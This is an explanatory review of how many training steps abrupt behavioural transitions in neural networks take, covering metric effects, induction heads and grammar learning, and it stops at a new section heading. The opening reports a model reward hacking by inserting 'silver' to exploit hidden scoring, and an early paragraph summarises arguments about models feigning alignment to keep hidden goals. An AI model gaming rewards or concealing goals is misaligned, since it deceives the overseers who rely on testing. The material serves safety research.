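# How many training steps qualitative transitions in neural networks take

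## Training steps, checkpoints and the width of a transition

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small updates called training steps. A network learns most things gradually, over thousands of steps. Sometimes, though, it acquires a new ability or habit within a short stretch of training, after a long stretch in which little seemed to change. Researchers call such a change a transition. The number of steps it takes matters because developers test a model only occasionally. If a model changes its behaviour within 20 steps and its developers test it every 100, one test will usually show no trace of the new behaviour and the next will show it complete.

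The figure of 20 steps comes from real training runs described in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), in which a small language model learned to include the word "silver" in its answers because a hidden part of the scoring rewarded it. The share of answers containing the word rose from near zero to about a half over roughly 20 steps of a 100-step run. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, could see this rise as it happened because it tracked the word throughout the run. Tests only at the start and end would have shown that the share had increased, but not how many steps the increase took.

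Some arguments about AI safety depend on the intermediate stages of a transition. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well in training in order to keep a hidden goal of its own. A model partway there would do worse, because its slightly longer-term goals would compete with immediate reward without yet being long-term enough to make deception worthwhile. Training should therefore push against those goals. The argument assumes that goals lengthen gradually, and it is weaker if a few updates can take a model from short-term to long-term goals.

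Anthropic makes a related argument about evidence in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It judges it very unlikely that its earlier models were covertly misaligned "without any intermediate failures providing us with evidence". This judgment rests mainly on those models' limited ability to hide anything, and the failures could appear in any of several models or during their use, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular number of training steps. But the failures must last until somebody looks for them. Anthropic also gave less weight than before to the continuity between successive models, because Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor by more than earlier releases had. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that if a capability can appear with a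 little more training, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance about the final model".

### What a step contains

In one step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how far the network's outputs are from what they should be (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens a model has seen equals the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step.

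The training program computes the loss or average reward at every step, so developers can log it with almost no extra computation. Testing the model on a separate set of questions takes extra time and computing power, so developers do it at intervals, on the model as it trains or on saved checkpoints. The measurement interval is the number of steps between consecutive tests of the same quantity. In practice, it ranges from a few steps to a few thousand.

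The documented transitions come from three kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and a single batch can hold millions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on complete outputs that it generates itself, called rollouts. A scoring program or another model grades the rollouts, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

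The amount of training in a step therefore varies widely, and working it out takes some care even within one kind of training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on good and bad financial advice. They list a batch size of 2 but count 40 training examples by step 5, which makes eight examples per step. The likely reason is gradient accumulation, a common technique in which the program adds up the corrections from several small batches before it changes the weights once. Multiplying the number of steps by the stated batch size would therefore undercount the examples by a factor of four.

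### Onset, delay and width

For a quantity that changes during training, such as test accuracy, the onset is the first step at which it passes a stated threshold. The delay is the number of steps before the onset, during which the quantity stays near its starting value. The width is the number of steps it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change. A model can have a delay of 50,000 steps and a width of 100, or the reverse.

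Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that researchers tend to call a case more "grokking-like" when the gap between training and test performance is longer, and also when the jump is more abrupt. The length of the gap and the abruptness of the jump are separate properties, but using the same term for both makes them easy to confuse.

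Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, noticed that earlier work had measured the delay at length and had almost ignored the abruptness. Their remedy was to fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy. For accuracy that rises from 0 to 1, the curve is

$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\big(s\,(t - t^*)\big)$$

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The midpoint $t^*$ is the time at which accuracy reaches 50%, and a larger sharpness $s$ means a faster rise. Miller and colleagues measure time in epochs, or full passes through the training data, so converting to steps means multiplying by the number of steps per epoch.

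The 10–90% width follows directly. Accuracy is 0.9 when the error function equals 0.8, and that happens when its argument is about 0.906. The 90% point therefore lies 0.906/$s$ after the midpoint. By symmetry the 10% point lies equally far before it, and

$$\text{width} = \frac{2 \times 0.906}{s} \approx \frac{1.81}{s}$$

The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is $s/\sqrt{\pi}$. The width is thus about 1.02 divided by the steepest slope, so a reader can estimate it quickly from a published plot. For example, if accuracy climbs at most 5 percentage points per step, the transition takes about 20 steps.

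On many tasks, accuracy starts above zero. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%, for example, and Miller and colleagues then fit a curve from 0.5 to 1 by replacing the two halves with 3/4 and 1/4. (Their general formula wrongly gives the second constant as the whole rise, but their fits correctly use half the rise.) The width is still 1.81/$s$, but it now covers the climb from 55% to 95%.

Other researchers prefer the logistic curve, $A(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-k(t - t^*)})$. It reaches 90% when $e^{-k(t-t^*)} = 1/9$, which happens $\ln 9 / k$ after the midpoint. The curve is symmetric about the midpoint, so its width from 10% to 90% is $2 \ln 9 / k \approx 4.39/k$.

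Miller and colleagues used their fit to test whether longer delays come with sharper transitions. They measured the delay as a relative gap, which is the midpoint of the test curve divided by the midpoint of the training curve, minus one. If training accuracy reaches its midpoint at epoch 100 and test accuracy at epoch 1,000, the gap is 9. They used two setups, a simple linear model that learned to copy another and a small network that learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In the second, they added useless random bits to the input to lengthen the delay. In both, test accuracy rose more gradually when it rose later, so a long delay is not evidence of a sudden transition. These are toy problems, and the explanations Miller and colleagues offer are tentative.

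### A worked example

Suppose a model's accuracy on some task follows the error-function curve with $s = 0.09$ per step and its midpoint at step 5,040. The width is 1.81/0.09, or about 20 steps. Accuracy is 0.5% at step 5,020, 10% at step 5,030, 50% at step 5,040, 90% at step 5,050 and 99.5% at step 5,060.

Now suppose the developers test at steps 5,000 and 5,100 and get 0% and then 100%. They can conclude that the change happened within those 100 steps and that its width was less than 100, but little else, because a width of 5 steps or 40 would have given nearly the same two readings. Tests every 5 steps would have given them four or five readings on the slope, enough for a decent fit.

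A logistic curve with the same midpoint and 20-step width as the error function looks almost identical on a plot. But 40 steps before the midpoint, at step 5,000, the logistic curve puts the success rate at about 1 in 6,000, and the error function puts it at about 1 in 5.6 million. A developer who sampled some tens of thousands of answers at that step would find a few successes if the logistic curve were right, and almost certainly none if the error function were. Miller and colleagues chose the midpoint for their measurements because an S-shaped fit is best there, but a good fit at the midpoint gives almost no information about the tail. The width therefore doesn't show whether anything measurable comes before a transition.

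### Choices that change the reported duration

Published durations rarely use the same definition, and the differences are substantial. In the example above, the onset is step 5,022 with a threshold of 1%, step 5,030 with 10%, and step 5,059 with 99%. This spread is almost twice the width of the transition. The width is about 11 steps measured from 25% to 75%, and about 37 measured from 1% to 99%.

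Prime Intellect's figure of 20 steps also requires this conversion, because it covers a rise from "near 0" to about a half. If "near 0" means 1%, the 10–90% width is between 19 and 22 steps, depending on which of the two curves one assumes. If it means 5%, the width is 30 or 31 steps. Prime Intellect also reports how many steps various hacks took to reach 50%, but these counts include both the delay and the first half of the rise.

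Training curves are noisy, so people often plot a running average, which makes a transition look wider. Averaging over 50 steps makes the example's 20-step rise look about 44 steps long. Live dashboards usually average only the steps before each point, which also makes the rise appear about 25 steps late.

A logarithmic time axis gives each factor of ten equal space, so it compresses late changes and stretches early ones. If accuracy rises between steps 75,000 and 125,000 of a 200,000-step run, the rise fills a quarter of a linear axis and looks gradual. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the same rise fills about 4% of the axis and looks abrupt. The 90 steps from step 10 to step 100 fill almost a fifth of that logarithmic axis.

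The length of a transition can be measured in steps, in tokens or as a fraction of the run. Twenty steps are a fifth of a 100-step reinforcement-learning run and one five-thousandth of a 100,000-step pretraining run. With 4 million tokens per batch, they are 80 million tokens. If the developers double the batch size, the same 80 million tokens pass in ten steps, and only an experiment can settle whether the transition then takes ten steps or still takes 20. Steps are the natural unit for comparing a transition with a testing schedule, because developers usually set their schedules in steps. But step counts from different runs are close to meaningless without the batch sizes.

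### Jumps that come from the metric

The choice of what to measure has the largest effect. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that much of the suddenness of "emergent" abilities in large language models comes from the scoring. They were disputing a claim, popular at the time, that these abilities are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

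Their argument starts from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent (Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't, and use this as an approximation), accuracy is $p^L$. A smooth rise in $p$ then produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Their cases compare finished models of different sizes, not one model at different steps, but the arithmetic is the same along a training run. Let $p$ rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps:

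| Tokens in the answer | $p$ when accuracy is 10% | $p$ when accuracy is 90% | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 800 |
| 5 | 0.631 | 0.979 | 348 |
| 30 | 0.926 | 0.996 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 22 |

The same steady improvement gives a transition of 800 steps or of 22, depending only on how much the test demands at once.

Small test sets add to the effect. With 50 questions, the lowest score above zero is 2%. A model that solves 0.5% of such questions will score zero about 78% of the time, so a slow early rise looks like a flat line and the delay looks longer than it is.

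Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, accuracy on the longer problems jumped between the smaller models and the largest. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities other researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match with a target string and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 or 0. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how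 far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Part of the dispute that followed is about what should count as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total rise by the typical change from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies the score to four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent under Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion, though most people would call the last step a jump.

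Other replies tested the central claim that continuous metrics make the jumps disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most relevant to training steps because it examines intermediate checkpoints. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. This bend appeared in accuracy, and also in the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which are both continuous. The result is good evidence that a delay can persist when the metric changes, but weaker evidence about the transition's width in training steps, because performance is plotted against loss, which falls at a changing rate during training.

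*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data and others didn't. Instead of exact match, the paper used the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which is continuous but still depends on the worst token. The models still fell into two clusters, so thresholding alone can't explain the gap, although this result doesn't show how many steps a model needs to cross it. A third reply, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary growth, and interprets their agreement as a sign of real reorganisation.

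Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, which seems right. They also describe how a smooth metric can hide real jumps. If a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time, the overall loss averages them into a gentle slope. Gradual changes can also combine into a sharp one. In some controlled experiments, many attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, improved slowly in parallel, but their combined effect was sudden. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) goes further and argues that no loss curve can settle whether a jump is real, because some metrics register a new capability and others miss it. On this view, one has to look at what changed inside the network.

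A more practical reply, for anyone deciding when to test a model, is that the behaviour that matters is often all-or-nothing. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. In Prime Intellect's experiments, an answer either contains the word "silver" or doesn't, with no partial credit. If some harmful task takes 100 correct actions in a row, then $p^{100}$ is the rate at which the task succeeds, not an artefact of scoring, and a climb from 10% to 90% within 22 steps is a real increase in the number of successes.

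The continuous metric gives advance warning of the transition. In the table's 100-token case, accuracy is indistinguishable from zero at step 500 and reaches 10% at step 977. But $p$ rises at a constant rate from the start and is already 0.5 at step 500. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that such a change is predictable, provided someone knows which underlying quantity to track and has tracked it.

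For the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, it is often unclear what that quantity would be. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend, has no smooth and calibrated measure. In their experiments, a second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A cut-off like this can make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the share of continuous scores passing a threshold can change sharply even when the distribution of scores shifts smoothly. Suppose every answer is coherent and the average alignment score falls by one point per step, from 90 to 10, with individual answers scattered around it by about 5 points. The average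 has a width of 64 steps. The share of answers below 30 has a width of about 13 steps, and it reaches 10% only after the average has dropped by more than 50 points. Developers who kept the raw scores would see the decline much earlier, but without a calibrated scale they couldn't be sure that a fall from 90 to 70 reflected a real change in the model.

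## Induction heads in language model pretraining

One of the best-studied transitions in pretraining comes early, when a language model learns to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. It does this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier parts of a text to predict the later ones.

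### The circuit and its score

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights, which add up to 1, to that position and all earlier ones, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights.

Take the text "lamp Tuesday green lamp". Nothing in English determines the next word, but if the text is repeating itself, the next word is "Tuesday". Two heads in different layers can produce that prediction:

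1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head puts its weight on the position just before each token and copies that token's identity forward. The second position now holds "Tuesday" plus a mark that "lamp" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "lamp", with these marks. The second position matches, so most of the weight goes there.
3. The induction head copies "Tuesday" from that position to the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

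A single layer isn't enough, because a head computes each attention weight from only two positions, the current one and the one it may draw on. Without the first step, nothing at "Tuesday" shows that "lamp" came before it. The ordinary one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never developed induction heads.

To measure the second step, researchers feed the model random tokens and then the same tokens again, so that familiar phrases can't help. If the sequence has $n$ tokens and appears twice, a head's prefix-matching score is

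$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} w(i,\; i-n+1)$$

where $w(i,j)$ is the weight that the head at position $i$ puts on position $j$. Position $i-n$ holds the earlier copy of the current token, so position $i-n+1$ holds the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores 1. With 50 random tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, and tested the copying step separately.

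### Why the rise is steep

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the circuit forms in a setting small enough to run on a laptop. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give the label for the repeated character. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them was useless. The model soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a while and then rose to almost 100%.

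To find out why, Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three parts: copying the previous token forward, matching the current token against those copies, and copying the label to the output. They then trained models in which some of these parts worked perfectly from the start. When the model had only the last part left to learn, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau, and it did nearly the same when only the matching was left. When they supplied only the first part or only the last, a plateau and a sudden drop remained.

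They explain this with a toy model in which the output is a product of three quantities. In its simplest version, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ start near zero, and training should bring their product to 1 by reducing $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The push on $a$ is $bc(1-abc)$, which is tiny as long as $b$ and $c$ are tiny. No part is useful without the others, so all of them improve very slowly at first. If all three start at the same value $u$, then

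$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^2(1-u^3)$$

From a start at 0.01, the product takes about 98 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and only 2 more to reach 90%. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ reaches 10% almost at once and takes 2.2 units to go from there to 90%. So in this version the interaction barely changes the width of the rise, but it adds a delay so long that the rise looks sudden by comparison. Starting from 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves the delay and leaves the width unchanged.

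In the real circuit, however, supplying a part also shortened the drop itself. Singh and colleagues reported that the full drop took about 200,000 "iterations". They almost certainly mean sequences, since their standard run contained only a million sequences. At 32 sequences per batch, that is about 6,000 steps. The drop took about 2,300 steps when they supplied the previous-token part and about 1,600 when they supplied the final copying.

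In the toy model, the factors grow measurably before the transition. Each factor reaches 0.1 at time 90, when the product is still 0.001, and the product reaches 10% eight units later. Tracking the factors would therefore give a warning four times as long as the transition, but only after nine tenths of the delay had passed, because the factors also plateau. Singh and colleagues saw something similar when they took checkpoints from an ordinary run, replaced one part with a perfect version and measured the loss. The loss still dropped abruptly, even when the remaining part was one that a model learns smoothly in isolation.

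Making any one part harder to learn lengthens the delay. More kinds of characters slowed the matching but not the copying, more labels did the reverse, and both changes postponed the drop.

### The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first detailed account of this transition in language models. They examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, saving copies of each during training. Their main measure was an in-context learning score, the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which measures how much the model gains from the extra context. The gain was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Models of very different sizes ended up with almost the same score.

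Three other changes fell in the same window. Induction heads formed, as measured by the prefix-matching score. The overall loss curve had a visible bump, the only stretch of training in which its slope didn't steadily flatten. Olsson and colleagues also plotted how each model's losses on 10,000 individual tokens developed, and the path turned sharply in this window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to then.

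Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the rate of change of the in-context learning score. The 2.5 billion tokens therefore measure the duration of that change alone. The other three changes coincide with it, judging by the plots. More than 75% of the final in-context learning formed in the window, so the window's length is roughly comparable to a 10–90% width, which covers 80% of a change.

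The window is quite long, at about 2,400 steps, and runs from about step 2,400 to step 4,800. These figures assume about 1.05 million tokens per step, because the larger models had seen 2.15 billion tokens at step 2,048 and the small models trained at about the same rate. Olsson and colleagues, in their description of the small models, instead place the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which is about step 950 to step 2,900.

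The transition is considered abrupt partly because the training runs are long. In large models it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so it looks like a jump on a plot of the whole run. The small models trained for only 10,000 steps, so the same 2,400 steps would fill about a quarter of the plot.

The data support these numbers better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, so they had about 40 copies from within the transition. They saved the large models only when the step count doubled, so between steps 2,048 and 8,192 they had a single copy, at step 4,096. Changes thousands of steps apart can therefore appear to coincide, and Olsson and colleagues call the coincidence weaker evidence in large models.

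The evidence that the changes share a cause is better for small models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that removing the induction heads from a trained attention-only model removed almost all of its in-context learning. The paper also tested an altered architecture in which a head could use the preceding token directly, without help from an earlier layer. With this alteration, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. The product explanation would predict this, because the altered architecture already provides one of the parts.

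### A formula for the onset

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* whether the onset of induction heads can be calculated before training starts. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters from scratch, each on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context size (the number of tokens in a sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They also included six public models from the Pythia family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

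Each run had 30 checkpoints, saved every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. The best head's prefix-matching score at each checkpoint gives a curve, which was fitted with three straight segments, one for the initial flat stretch, one for the rise and one for the plateau. The onset is the bend between the first two segments, so it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

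A regression on the onsets of 35 models gave

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $U$ is the onset in steps, $B$ the number of sequences per batch and $C$ the number of tokens per sequence. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000.

The Pythia models used $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$. $B^{0.37}$ is about 13.0 and $C^{0.62}$ is about 113, so the onset is 574,000/(13.0 × 113), or about step 390. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the model has trained on 0.8 billion tokens by then.

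With $B = C = 2{,}048$, the first factor grows to 16.8 and the onset moves to about step 300, or 1.3 billion tokens. The number of tokens per step is then slightly beyond the fitted range, which ends at the Pythia models' 2.1 million.

The two examples show that changing the batch size changes both the step and the token count at which the onset occurs. Doubling the batch size makes the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. Doubling the context size makes it 35% earlier in steps but 30% later in tokens.

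Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, but the estimate is imprecise. For a tenfold larger model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% earlier to 33% later. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia models that share one batch size and one context size.

### How far the formula holds

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets. This figure is inflated because they computed it in tokens, so both the prediction and the observation contain the factor $B \times C$. That factor varies about 4,000-fold across the models, and two quantities that share such a factor will correlate strongly almost regardless of their other factors. In cross-validation, which is a fairer test, they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the onset in steps for the others. The predictions explained between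 77% and 93% of the variance.

They also trained six configurations with three random seeds each. The table compares the average measured onsets, converted from the logarithms they list, with the onsets the formula gives.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Onset by the formula (step) | Measured onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
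| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Standard deviations across seeds are only about 2% to 16%, so most of the mismatch comes from the formula, which is off by about a third in the worst cases. When the batch size increased from 128 to 512 sequences, the formula predicted that the onset would fall by 40%, but it fell by only 16%. When the sequence length increased from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the predicted drop was 35% and the actual drop was 11%. Larger batches and longer contexts seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes extrapolation risky.

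Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts may even delay the onset of induction heads. A longer context puts more tokens into each update and contains more repetition, but it also makes the right earlier position harder to find. Once the first two effects level off, the third could dominate. The researchers saw hints of this reversal and present their explanation only as plausible.

The formula does badly on the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. They used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, or 128 sequences per batch, so the formula predicts an onset near step 360. Even the earlier of the two published windows begins around step 950. There are at least three likely reasons for the gap: the two groups define the start of the transition differently, the context is four times longer than any in the fit, and the learning rate, which scales the size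 of each update, was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, or about 1,400 steps. The formula has no term for the learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak value for all the models they trained themselves. Step 390 is a reasonable estimate for models trained like Pythia, but it may be far off for a different schedule.

### What changes the onset and what changes the slope

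The formula covers only the onset. Aoyama and colleagues measured the steepness of the rise by the slope of the middle segment, and they found that different properties of training control onset and steepness.

Batch size affected the onset but had no consistent effect on the slope. More repetition in the data made the rise steeper and the final heads stronger, but had no significant effect on the onset. The experiments varied repetition by mixing passages in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurred twice with passages in which no pair did, in different proportions, while keeping batch and context size fixed. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

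With a longer context, induction heads start forming after fewer steps because each step includes more tokens. The rise is also steeper because a longer context contains more repeated pairs. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, more than 95% of passages had no repeated pair, and no induction heads formed.

In a further experiment on artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues separated how often a token recurs from how reliably the same token follows it. Reliability mattered more, and induction heads never formed when the same continuation followed only 10% of the time, however often tokens recurred.

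The choice of measure also shifts the onset. Besides prefix matching, Aoyama and colleagues tested whether the model's top prediction on repeated random tokens was correct, and they fitted a separate formula to this accuracy. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formulas put the onset near step 9,200 for accuracy and 2,800 for prefix matching. With Pythia's much larger batches, the onsets are close together, at about 450 for accuracy and 390 for prefix matching. Part of the lag arises because accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it stays at zero while the correct token rises from the bottom of the model's ranking to second place. The prefix-matching score can thus serve as a progress measure, but it may rise thousands of steps before accuracy in one configuration and only a few dozen in another.

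### A sharp onset and a slow completion

Aoyama and colleagues measured when the best head's score first bends, while Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, asked when the whole set of induction heads is in place. The June 2026 study covers three public models with roughly 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, trained on The Pile (a mixed collection of text), and OLMo 1B and OLMoE, both trained on DCLM (a collection of web text). Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention weight on the correct position was at least 50 times its average weight elsewhere.

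By this count, the circuit reached its final size of three to six heads after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The formula gives an onset of 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia, so its circuit seems to be complete only after about seven times as many tokens.

Some of that gap comes from sparse checkpoints. Each date is the first tested checkpoint where the heads were present, and they could have formed well before it. In Pythia, the previous checkpoint in the main series was at 1.1 billion tokens. In OLMoE, 20 billion is the earliest checkpoint the developers published, so it sets only an upper limit on when the heads formed and doesn't show how long the transition took. The difference between the two datasets is therefore uncertain. It would fit the finding that repetition steepens the rise, since Aoyama and colleagues measured much more repetition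 in The Pile than in two web collections, but they didn't measure DCLM.

The rest of the gap is probably real, because the heads don't all form at once. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, all eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, but at different times. The first and strongest head could reach 98% accuracy without the others. A model can therefore acquire most of the ability when its first good head forms and keep adding heads long afterwards, even if each head forms quickly.

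Pythia 1B shows both. The strongest head in the finished model had a selectivity (Xu's ratio) of 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512, so its selectivity began to rise at about the onset step the formula predicts. Pythia 1B was one of the models used to fit the formula, so this doesn't independently confirm it. No head had a selectivity above 50 at step 512, but in a separate measurement at step 1,000 the best head had reached 125. The number of heads with selectivity above the noise level rose from 20 at step 1,000 to 33 at step 5,000, so roughly 60% of those 33 heads were detectable by step 1,000 and the rest took up to 4,000 more steps.

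The width of the transition then depends on what one counts:

| What changes | Model | Steps between which it happens | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score, in the window of Olsson and colleagues | Several sizes | 2,400 and 4,800 | About 2,400 |
| Best head goes from below 50 to 125 | Pythia 1B | 512 and 1,000 | Under 490 |
| Circuit grows from no heads to at least five | Pythia 1B | 512 and 3,000 | Under 2,500 |
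| Circuit grows from no heads to three | OLMo 1B | 0 and 11,000 | Under 11,000 |
| Every head of the final circuit has passed 50 at some point | Pythia 1B | 512 and 38,000 | 9,000 to 37,500 |

The OLMo row is imprecise because Xu's counts are inconsistent about whether the model's first induction head appears by 2 billion tokens or only by 10 billion.

Xu also looked for an earlier sign in the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions that a head's outputs occupy across many test sequences. For the strongest head in Pythia 1B, the ratio jumped from 2.6 at step 64 to 27 at step 256, before the head had any preference for the correct position. Xu compares step 256 with step 3,000 and describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens. If the head that stood at 125 at step 1,000 was the same one, the lead is at most about fourfold. The ratio also rises in heads that specialise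 in something else, so a rise indicates that a head is changing but not what it will do.

The last row of the table covers such a wide range because the heads that make up the circuit keep changing. The heads that formed first and the heads in the finished model overlap by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads at the first checkpoint had selectivity scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. To test whether such heads had stopped contributing, Xu switched them off and measured accuracy on the induction test. In Pythia, removing the early heads lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the circuit first appeared but had no effect at the end, by which time they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their weight on the first token. In OLMoE, removing the head that had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3 points. That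 head was now detecting earlier copies of the current token, a different role in the same circuit that Xu's selectivity threshold for induction heads doesn't capture.

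## Grammar and attention sinks, two slower changes in pretraining

Language models learn much of their grammar early in pretraining, around when induction heads form. Attention sinks, where heads put most of their attention on the first token, usually spread later and over a much longer period. Researchers have timed both changes in several models, and the durations vary widely.

### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

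A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50% on average. BLiMP, a widely used English test, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each covering one type of construction.

A model like Pythia reads from left to right, so a sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. BERT, an older kind of language model, learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To score a sentence with BERT, researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. If the average per token is −0.8 for the sentence with "themselves" and −6.0 for the one with "himself", the model passes. It would also pass with −0.8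 and −0.9, so accuracy on minimal pairs is all-or-nothing and can make a gradual change look sudden.

### The rise in Pythia and other models

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through pretraining. On pairs that test subject-verb agreement, Pythia 1B scored about 50% after 128 million tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. Pythia trained on 2 million tokens per step, so the rise happened between steps 64 and 2,000.

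Those 1,900 steps fill 1.4% of a linear axis covering the whole 143,000-step run, so the rise looks like a vertical jump. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, they fill 29%, and the rise looks gradual.

Bayazit and colleagues also noticed a smaller bend in the rise at 1 billion tokens, or about step 500. They suggest that the model first learns simpler cases, such as irregular plural subjects ("women"), and later learns to handle sentences in which another clause separates the subject from the verb. To see what changed inside the model, they trained crosscoders, networks that represent the internal activity of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Some features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to a single word, such as "woman". At 4 billion tokens, the model also relied on a feature for plural nouns that refer to people.

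Other models followed different schedules. OLMo 1B improved in stages, with milestones at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens (about steps 1,000, 2,000 and 16,000). BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, improved sharply on a similar test in many languages somewhere between 550 million and 6 billion tokens, though the amount varied by language.

### Attention structure before grammar

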